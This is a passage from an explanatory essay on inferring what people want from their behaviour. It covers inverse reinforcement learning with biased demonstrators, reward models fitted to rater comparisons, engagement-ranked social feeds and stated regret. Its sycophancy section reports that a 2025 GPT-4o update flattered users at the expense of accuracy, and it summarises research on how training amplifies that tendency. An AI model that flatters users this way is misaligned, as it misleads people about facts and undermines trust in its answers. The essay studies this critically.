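|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |

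Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But the demonstrators most like the smoker are the noisy ones who struggle with temptation, and for them the near-optimal method did about as well as assuming Boltzmann rationality. Only known rewards made a large difference.

Shah and colleagues were pessimistic about the approach because the network only approximates good planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1 percent. The exact planner scored 96.1 percent even for the naive demonstrator, which it wrongly modelled as optimal. They concluded that approximating the planner lowers the score more than learning the bias raises it. This holds for demonstrators who act without noise, but for the Boltzmann demonstrator the exact planner scored only 8.7 percent, and its average of 71.9 percent was well below that of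 either learned planner.

Without the near-optimal starting point, the network adjusted the planner and the rewards together from scratch, and the rewards it found were worth only 2.6 percent of the maximum. Yet it predicted 72.4 percent of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids correctly, compared with 63.6 percent when it had the starting point. A developer who chose between the two versions by their predictions would therefore have kept the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

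The assumption of a single planner is factual, and Shah and colleagues call it strong because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. The other two assumptions depend on value judgments. A programmer who supplies known rewards must specify what the person wanted in some tasks, and the method then treats any behaviour that falls short of that as biased.

Suppose the tasks with known rewards are the smoker's meals. If the programmer records that the smoker wanted to eat healthily, the network learns that this person gives in to immediate pleasures, and it will interpret the smoking as a lapse. If the programmer records that the smoker wanted to enjoy the food, the network learns from the same meals that this person gets what they want, and it will infer that they want to smoke. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which reward to record because they specified it.

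Assuming that a person is nearly optimal is less modest than it sounds, because whether they are depends on the reward function. Someone who smokes on 95 occasions out of 100 is close to optimal if they value smoking and very far from it if they value abstaining. Starting from a perfect planner therefore favours the view that the smoker wants to smoke.

### What a wrong model costs

Almost all of this research uses simulated people because, as *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains, testing an algorithm on real people would require already knowing their reward functions. Experimenters would have to infer these from behaviour or self-reports, and they would never notice if they were wrong about the biases affecting either.

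Chan and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a reward function and then distorted the person's planning in one of several ways, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an illusion of control. They call a person irrational if, for at least one reward function, the person's policy earns less reward than the best policy would. Under this definition, the reward is fixed first and any shortfall is an error, so the experimenter has classified every choice before the inference starts.

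Their main finding is that irrational people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, provided the observer has the right model of their irrationality. Suppose a person values option A more than option B, and the observer wants to know whether the difference is 1 or 3. A perfectly rational person takes A every time in both cases, so their choices don't reveal the size of the difference. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes A 73 percent of the time if the difference is 1 and 95 percent of the time if it is 3, so the observer can tell which it is after seeing enough choices.

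The same thing happened in a driving simulator, where the observer chose among four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25 percent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough, and the typical probability rose to 50 percent. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots.

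The advantage can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards were sometimes worse than the observer's initial guesses. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much larger. But observers who assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did observers who modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

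How close a model has to be depends on the situation. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that one can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The Boltzmann formula illustrates how this can happen. Someone who picks an option once in a thousand choices behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it once in a million. But with β = 1, the formula implies that the option's reward is 6.9 lower than the alternative's for the first person and 13.8 lower for the second.

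Hong and colleagues also identify reasonable assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the Boltzmann case with two options, this holds if the person picks each option at least a tenth of the time. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability then changes the inferred difference in reward by at most about 0.11.

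This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve models of people, but it is hard to use as a guarantee. The error is the gap between how people act on their true rewards and how the model predicts they would act on them, so measuring it for the smoker requires first knowing what the smoker wants.

Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), study how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Even the choice between two plausible discount rates can change the inferred reward considerably. Suppose a person is indifferent between a cigarette that brings pleasure worth 10 and avoiding some harm in ten years' time. If each year of delay reduces the harm's weight by 10 percent, avoiding the harm must be worth 28.7.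 If the reduction is 5 percent, it must be worth 16.7. Both figures fit the person's indifference, but the first is about 70 percent larger.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both ambiguity, where several reward functions fit the behaviour, and misspecification, where the observer's model of the behaviour is wrong. An observer with the right model can at least list the reward functions that fit and be cautious, but if the model is wrong, more data may only make the observer more confident in a false answer.

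### Inferring biases when the rewards are known

If a programmer already knows what people want, behaviour can reveal their biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply this idea to drivers, who can't pay attention to everything on the road. In their model, a driver notices some set of objects *C* and plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of noticing that set is

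$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)\big)$$

Here *V*(*s*, π<sub>*C*</sub>) is the reward the driver will actually earn by planning with those objects in mind, |*C*| is the number of objects, which stands for mental effort, and *H*<sub>λ</sub> represents habits such as overlooking ice. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have that habit, while someone from North Dakota probably wouldn't.

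Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover the habits from their routes. They succeeded for ice and traffic cones but did less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their habits, so the habits were harder to infer from their routes. The method also worked for simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded from real roads, using 12 minutes of driving from each.

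They then gave routes from a driver who overlooks ice to an ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes that the driver sees everything. The algorithm could explain the routes only by adding a bonus for driving over ice, adding noise or changing the discount rate, and it did so badly. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the reconstructed driver mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

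This failure is weaker evidence against IRL than it may seem, because the only reward the algorithm could add was a bonus for ice between cones. With a separate reward for each action in each state, it could have matched how often the driver took each action. But it would still have explained the driver's inattention as a preference for ice, and a system trying to help the driver might then have looked for icier roads.

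The method identifies habits of attention, assuming that the rewards are known and that the programmer has listed the possible habits. The normative judgement is in the rewards, which are 100 for arriving, −100 for hitting a parked car and −10 for hitting a cone. Hardly anyone would object to those, but a similar list for the smoker would have to include a number for cigarettes, which is what the observer was trying to find out. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

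Economists use the same strategy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, whose reward is plausibly 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Fixing the reward let the researchers estimate servers' beliefs about their chances with each type of serve, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. Rawat and Rust also describe a method that estimates rewards and the cost of attention together, by assuming that people divide their attention optimally given that cost. This assumption replaces the known rewards by ruling out the possibility that people pay attention to the wrong things.

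### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person's policy stays the same, but people change their behaviour as they learn. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that this can help an observer infer what people prefer. They imagine a choice between two actions, one of which usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana. If the outcomes are instead completely random, a person who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. But someone who doesn't know this will tend to repeat an action that produced the fruit they like and abandon one that didn't, which lets the observer see which fruit that is.

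An observer infers a demonstrator's reward function badly if it ignores that the demonstrator is still learning. In a grid with 25 possible reward functions, a random guess has a 4 percent chance of being right. When Giles and Chan's algorithm treated the learner's policy as fixed, it did only slightly better than that after 181 demonstrations. When it allowed for learning, it usually did much better, even with some details of the learning process wrong.

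In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues worked out what an observer can identify in such cases. They begin with the weak assumption that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the person's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. Under this assumption, an observer can learn only which action is best in each state.

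The proof uses a person who always does the same thing. Someone who watches a thriller every night has no regret, whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all films equally. The observer can safely recommend another thriller, but can't tell whether the person would mind a comedy if the thrillers ran out.

The observer can identify more if the person is a Boltzmann-rational learner, who has an estimate of each option's reward, chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and gradually corrects the estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer the rewards from *p<sub>t</sub>*(*a*), the share of past choices in which the person took option *a*:

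$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big)$$

where |*A*| is the number of options and the rewards add up to zero. They prove that the error in these rewards is at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta\,\kappa_t}\,\max_a\,\big|p_t(a) - p^*(a)\big|$$

where *p*\* gives the probabilities the person would settle on after learning everything, and κ<sub>*t*</sub> is the smallest probability in either *p<sub>t</sub>* or *p*\*. The bound becomes useless when some option is extremely rare, as in the comparison between once in a thousand and once in a million. Otherwise, if the person learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

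This result lets the observer identify the whole reward function, but only if the observer knows β and the person's estimates approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality doesn't represent the limits of human thinking, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of every option's value.

The assumption that estimates approach the truth also contains the normative judgement, because it treats people's later choices as better evidence of what they want than their earlier ones. This seems reasonable for someone working out which films they enjoy. But suppose a teenager coughs through a first cigarette, smokes a few at parties that year, and is smoking daily by the age of 20. An observer who makes this assumption will conclude that the teenager gradually discovered how much they like smoking. An observer who thinks the teenager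 became addicted would give more weight to the first year, and the choices fit both accounts.

### Treating every choice as rational

Economists mostly model sequences of choices without biases, because they attribute apparent lapses to reasons the analyst can't see. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey sets out what these models can identify. If β is known, the odds of one action against another reveal only the difference between their long-run values, as in the smoker's case.

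To turn these differences into exact rewards, the analyst needs to know how much the person discounts the future, what the person believes each action will lead to, and the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and they look for an anchor action with an obvious value. Researchers studying readers of serialised online fiction, for example, assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero.

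An analyst who gets the anchor wrong will still fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the smoker lights up on 95 of 100 evenings with friends, and ignore any later consequences. With β = 1, smoking is again worth 2.94 more than abstaining. If abstaining is worth zero, a cigarette is worth 2.94, and a helpful system would arrange more evenings like these. But if abstaining is worth −4, because sitting among smokers without a cigarette is miserable, the cigarette is worth −1.06. It then only relieves the craving, and the system would do better to find the smoker a treatment for cravings or a different way to spend the evening.

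Which anchor is right is partly a factual question that researchers could study by asking smokers or watching them in other circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in a second, sufficiently different environment can be enough, but the proof assumes that the person responds rationally in both environments.

That assumption introduces the normative judgement. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which taxes new cars very heavily. The researchers used the cars Danish drivers bought under the existing taxes to estimate what drivers want, then predicted what would happen under different taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would increase revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most Danes better off. The predictions about revenue and emissions depend only on what drivers would do, but the conclusion that most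 people would be better off also depends on treating their choices of car as correct.

Rawat and Rust themselves question whether people choose optimally. They point out that people can't be perfect optimisers, because a computer program can beat every human at chess. They also say that economists and computer scientists have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who choose imperfectly. If many Danish drivers misjudge how much they will spend on petrol, the forecast of car sales could still be accurate while the estimated gain in welfare is wrong.

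## Learning from comparisons, ratings and clicks

Economists who assume that people's car purchases are correct usually say so. The same assumption is harder to spot in systems that learn from human feedback. People pick the better of two chatbot answers, press a thumbs-up button or linger on a post, and developers turn these signals into a score for the system to maximise, choosing a formula and how much weight each signal gets. When people's choices conflict, the formula and weights determine which choices the system treats as mistakes, even if nobody meant to classify them.

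### One score for three replies

Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot how to get through a party without smoking, and raters compare three replies. Reply A is detailed, B is friendly and C is short. Most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The developer shows each pair equally often and fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply one score.

| Comparison | Raters who chose the first reply | Bradley–Terry prediction |
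|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% | 63% |
| B or C | 60% | 43% |
| C or A | 60% | 43% |

The best-fitting scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Scores on a single scale can't form a cycle, and the model predicts the wrong majority in two of the three comparisons. The formula attributes any choice that goes against the scores to chance, so the 60 percent of raters who preferred C to A are treated as having picked the worse reply by chance. A chatbot that maximised the score would always give A.

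The scores come from a simple condition. At the best fit, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each reply. If *u*(*a*) is the score of reply *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who choose *a* over *b*, then

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

A reply with a higher score has a higher total on the left, so the scores rank the replies by average win rate, which is 60 percent for A, 50 percent for C and 40 percent for B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds for any set of options. They point out that ranking this way amounts to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives candidates a point for every rival they beat on each ballot.

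Under the Borda count, a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. If the developer had never shown reply B, C would have come first, because it beats A by 60 to 40. The raters' opinions of A and C are the same with or without B.

### What the comparisons leave out

These percentages could come from different groups of raters. Perhaps 40 percent rank the replies A, B, C, another 40 percent rank them C, A, B, and the rest rank them B, C, A. Each rater is then consistent, and only the majorities form a cycle. Or each rater may be inconsistent, caring about detail when comparing A with B but about brevity when comparing A with C.

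*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can capture a set of preferences only if they contain no such cycle. It allows for cycles in groups but rules them out for individuals, arguing that nobody could align a model with a person who had them. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that such people don't exist or that their preferences are mistaken. Thoma's flat-hunter, for example, had cyclic preferences for understandable reasons.

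Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data the model learns from, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80 percent of users with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and 10 to everyone else. Giving the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per user on average, but 80 percent of users vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

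If the information were worth only 1 to low-income students, the average would be −0.6, and removing it would be right by the same standard. Users would make the same comparisons in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons could get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the standard fit does rank options by their average value when the hidden influences are random and affect every option alike. Temptation doesn't meet that condition, because it favours particular options.

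They treat irrationality as one more kind of hidden context. In their model, each person has an underlying value for every option, plus an error that the developer can't see. A rater's mistakes and a rater's income are then handled the same way mathematically, and the fitted model averages over both. A developer may want to count the wishes of poor students but not the mistakes of tired raters. The comparisons don't show which is which, so someone has to label them.

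Raters' unstated beliefs about the system can also influence their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one further away. A rater who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to swerve will prefer the detour, even if both want to arrive quickly and safely. A standard fit could wrongly attribute the second rater's choice to a preference for longer routes rather than to doubts about the car.

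To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Some participants first saw a clip of the car driving well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and others saw no clip. After exclusions, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no clip.

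Dandekar and colleagues call a rater's belief ideal if the resulting ratings produce the best possible system after training. This standard takes the goal as given and applies only to the belief, so correcting raters requires little normative judgement. They recommend showing raters representative clips of the system's behaviour, because a developer could steer the ratings by hiding the system's failures.

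### Methods that keep the disagreement

Developers can avoid forcing a cycle into a ranking by giving each reply more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each reply as an arrow. In the simplest version the arrows lie on a flat surface, and the log-odds that raters choose reply *i* over reply *j* are

$$s(i \succ j) = |v_i|\,|v_j|\,\sin\theta_{ij}$$

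where |*v<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of the arrow for *i* and θ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the angle from *i* to *j*. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a perfect cycle. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so each reply beats the next about 70 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from an existing dataset that scores answers on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 50 to 63 percent for Bradley–Terry. This shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how often raters produce them, because the researchers constructed these cycles themselves. On a benchmark of ordinary comparisons, the model's gain over Bradley–Terry was 7.4 percentage points with a small language model and 1.3 with a larger one.

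A developer who keeps the cycle still has to decide what the chatbot should say. One approach treats training as a game in which the chatbot must do as well as possible against any rival. For the smoker's three replies, the chatbot would give C 60 percent of the time and A and B 20 percent each, because raters would then not prefer any rival more than half the time. A chatbot trained with Bradley–Terry on the same data would always give A. The game-based method counts every recorded choice equally, so it keeps the raters' careless clicks along with their tastes.

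*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a method that separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A developer could discard the cyclic part as error, but the separation is mathematical and can't show whether a particular cycle came from confusion or from caring about several things at once.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop showed that the method had detected the hidden difference.

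They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that raters disagree about. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66 percent instead of 68. Caution makes sense when raters disagree about danger, but the same rule could reject a joke that most people love and a few dislike in favour of one that everyone is indifferent to.

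Developers can also record the context and include it in the model. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford University course slides, describes an assistant that learns from scientists who review conference papers. Overworked reviewers become less tolerant of mediocre papers. According to the slides, a Bradley–Terry model in effect treats such changes as irrational and ignores them, so it fits junior reviewers and those with caring duties less well. Adding a term for workload improves the predictions. The developer must still decide whether the assistant should help a tired reviewer be as harsh as they currently feel, or as generous as they would be after a rest.

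### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update's combined changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

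Users in a small trial liked the new model, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision, adding that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". If the thumbs-up ratings needed interpreting, OpenAI must have had some other standard for a good answer.

OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This suggests that users would have come to like the model less, which OpenAI could test by asking them again later. OpenAI also warned that the model could fuel anger or encourage impulsive actions, which would be a reason to change it even if users never stopped liking it. Finally, it cited its Model Spec, which describes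 how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

The case for discounting users' approval is strongest when flattery misleads them about facts. If someone wants to know whether the sums in a business plan add up and the chatbot wrongly says yes, they have not got what they wanted, even if they are pleased. The case is weaker when someone has had a bad day, wants encouragement and knows that the chatbot is providing it, because discounting their thumbs-up requires a view about what is good for them.

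Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as affirming a user's belief even when this conflicts with "factual accuracy or sound judgment". They show that training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than other answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 30 percent of its answers, the reward model gives those answers one extra point, and training multiplies an answer's odds by *e* for each point. After training, the model will agree 54 percent of the time. Subtracting that point from the reward brings the figure back to 30 percent.

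Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind that keeps sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. Their target is therefore how often the model agreed with users before this training. That baseline is convenient, but 30 percent may not have been the right amount. A developer who wanted a different amount would need to say which agreeable answers were bad, and "sound judgment" is harder to check than factual accuracy.

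*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) assumes that raters have a "true preference function" that would distinguish better answers from merely agreeable ones, and argues that no amount of comparison data can fully capture it. If so, the claim that raters would truly rank honesty above agreement needs support from something other than comparisons.

Agreement between raters provides little evidence that their ratings are unbiased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, which agreement checks won't reveal. If everyone rates answers at the end of a long shift, for example, they may all favour whichever answer is easiest to approve.

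### Length and other surface features

Developers also try to correct for a liking for long answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo, reports both a raw win rate and one that adjusts for length. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare two chatbots that they had trained from the same starting model, one with a Bradley–Terry reward model and one with their own. After three rounds of training, the results were as follows, with length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

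| Reward model used in training | Average length of answer | Raw win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1,969 | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 3,249 | 41.5% | 39.0% |

The judge preferred the wordier chatbot until the test adjusted for length, so which training method did better depends on whether preferring length is a bias. The adjustment is fair if the extra text is padding, but it removes credit the answer earned if that text answers the question the user would have asked next. To tell a preference for padding from a preference for thoroughness, a developer could ask judges to compare answers with copies padded out by repetition. Hardly anyone would defend a preference for the padded copies, but a preference for thorough answers is easier to defend.

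*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models distinguish a user's values from surface features of this sort. It shows a model a user who repeatedly chooses one pairing of value and style over another, such as avoiding harm in formal language over promoting justice in informal language. It then swaps the styles and has the model predict whether the user will choose avoiding harm in informal language or promoting justice in formal language.

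Nine models from 2024 and early 2025, all since superseded, followed the value in only 30 percent of cases on average. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and showing the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference.

The user's earlier choices fit both predictions equally well, because the value and the style always appeared together. The benchmark's designers count the value as the better answer because they consider values deep and styles shallow. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they define deep values as things people want to want. Raters could usually tell values from styles, but this doesn't show that values guided the imaginary user's choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable.

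In a follow-up experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the deep value, but the average rose only to 33 percent. This is clearer evidence of a weakness in the models. They had been told which feature should count, so the remaining errors were failures to identify the value or apply it.

### Clicks and considered wishes

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicting *engagement*, such as whether a user will like a post, reply to it or keep watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

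In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the thoughtful side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the post grabs the impulsive side, which then makes the user read the next one regardless. Let *v* be the average value of a post to the thoughtful side while it still wants more, and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The average number of posts read, *N*, and the net benefit of a visit, *U*, are then

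$$N = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v}{1-q} - W N$$

The first term of *N* counts the posts that the thoughtful side wanted, and the second counts those the user reads on impulse afterwards. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, four versions of a feed compare as follows:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts wanted | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
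| More worthwhile | 0.857 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Extremely gripping | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 14 | −4 |

Making the feed more worthwhile helps users and making it more gripping harms them, but both changes increase the average visit from six posts to eight. A company that measured only the length of visits couldn't tell the two changes apart. If it kept making the feed more gripping, visits would get longer until users foresaw that logging in would leave them worse off and stopped coming.

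Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to benefit its users, so its error comes entirely from taking behaviour at face value. But their figures for net benefit count only benefit to the user's thoughtful side. They acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two conflicting sets of preferences, but they chose to treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the "actual" ones. Their model shows what goes wrong if that choice is right, so it can't also be evidence for the choice.

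In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between engagement and users' stated wishes on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

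Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. So engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, but not to what they said they wanted across the whole feed.

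Some kinds of engagement can also reflect people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with those in posts the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The posts that people liked and shared matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less.

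According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and their records of individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. But an engineer who sets the weight of a reply is already deciding whether an angry response counts as a sign of wanting more, and click records can't be used to determine what that weight should be.

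Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, choosing the ten that the user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. One argument for such a feed is that people plausibly answer a survey more thoughtfully than they scroll. However, Milli and colleagues note that economists often distrust survey answers because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

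The third feed was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Epstein's team built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, and he similarly worries that it could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes (Stanford University, 2026).

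Other researchers had found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, and they attributed favouritism towards one's own group to fast, automatic thinking. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, where people seem to favour their own side even on reflection. If a platform should prioritise stated preferences because they are more considered, it should also respect people's stated preference for their own political side.

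Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. The feed may well be better, but users had said they wanted both tweets equally, so the reason for choosing the less hostile one is a view about how people should treat their opponents.

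## Evidence from regret, higher-order preferences and experiments on the user

A platform that asks people which posts they want to see has more evidence than their clicks alone, but it must still decide how far to trust the answers. Researchers have proposed other evidence about which choices are mistakes, including people's regret, their wishes about their own desires, their mental processes and their reactions when someone changes their situation. Such evidence can rule out explanations that fit a person's ordinary behaviour, but only if the observer makes assumptions about what it means. Some of these assumptions are claims about how minds work, while others are judgements about which of a person's attitudes should count.

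### Regret

People often conclude that they made a mistake because they regret what they did. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong asks what a system could learn if it treated stated regret as accurate. (Regret here is the feeling, not the shortfall in reward that machine learning researchers call by the same name.)

He imagines someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who then says whether they are happy with the gift. Four numbers describe what this person values:

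- α is how much more they value the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much they like saying "I'm happy", whatever the gift.
- γ is how much more they like saying it if they got the sword.
- δ is how much more they like saying it if they got the iPhone.

Suppose the person says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. If they are fully rational, then

$$\beta + \gamma \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta + \delta \le 0$$

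If the person always does the opposite of what would serve them, both inequalities are reversed. Neither inequality contains α, the number the observer is trying to learn, because the person didn't choose the gift and might value the words for their own sake. Assuming that stated regret is accurate adds α ≥ 0, which means the person values the sword at least as much as the iPhone.

This still doesn't rule out someone who wants the sword, intends to hide that and lies badly. The observer can learn more by letting the person try to influence which gift they get. If they work to get the sword and then say they wanted it, a single rational planner explains both. The rival explanation requires a planner that is good at getting things but very bad at talking about them. Once the observer accepts regret as evidence, a preference for simple explanations becomes useful, although it can't identify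 anyone's values by itself.

But people don't always mean what they say about a gift, especially when a beloved, formal relative has just handed it to them. Armstrong accepts that the reliability of regret depends on context in complicated ways, and a rule for interpreting regret would no longer be simple if it had many exceptions. A reader of his post added that if someone regretted every choice they made, their regret would reveal nothing. Asking people which of their regrets are genuine would help, but the observer would then have to trust their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

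Sincere regret may also be about the outcome rather than the decision. Someone who loses a bet at excellent odds may wish they hadn't made it but still be willing to make the same bet again. "I knew it was wrong when I did it" is better evidence of a mistake, and the smoker may well say this the next morning. But as with Joe and his cake, a smoker who stays indoors while everyone else goes out for a cigarette may also regret not joining them by the end of the evening.

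People's regrets also depend on what they find out. A system that tried only to prevent regret could succeed by keeping the smoker from learning what the cigarettes had done to their lungs. Armstrong warns that designers must balance regret against other assumptions to avoid building such a "regret-minimiser".

### Bidding for chocolate

Another of Armstrong's examples shows how many explanations can fit even a few simple purchases. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules encourage people to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. They value their favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions the number 60 or the number 0, then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". The bids are:

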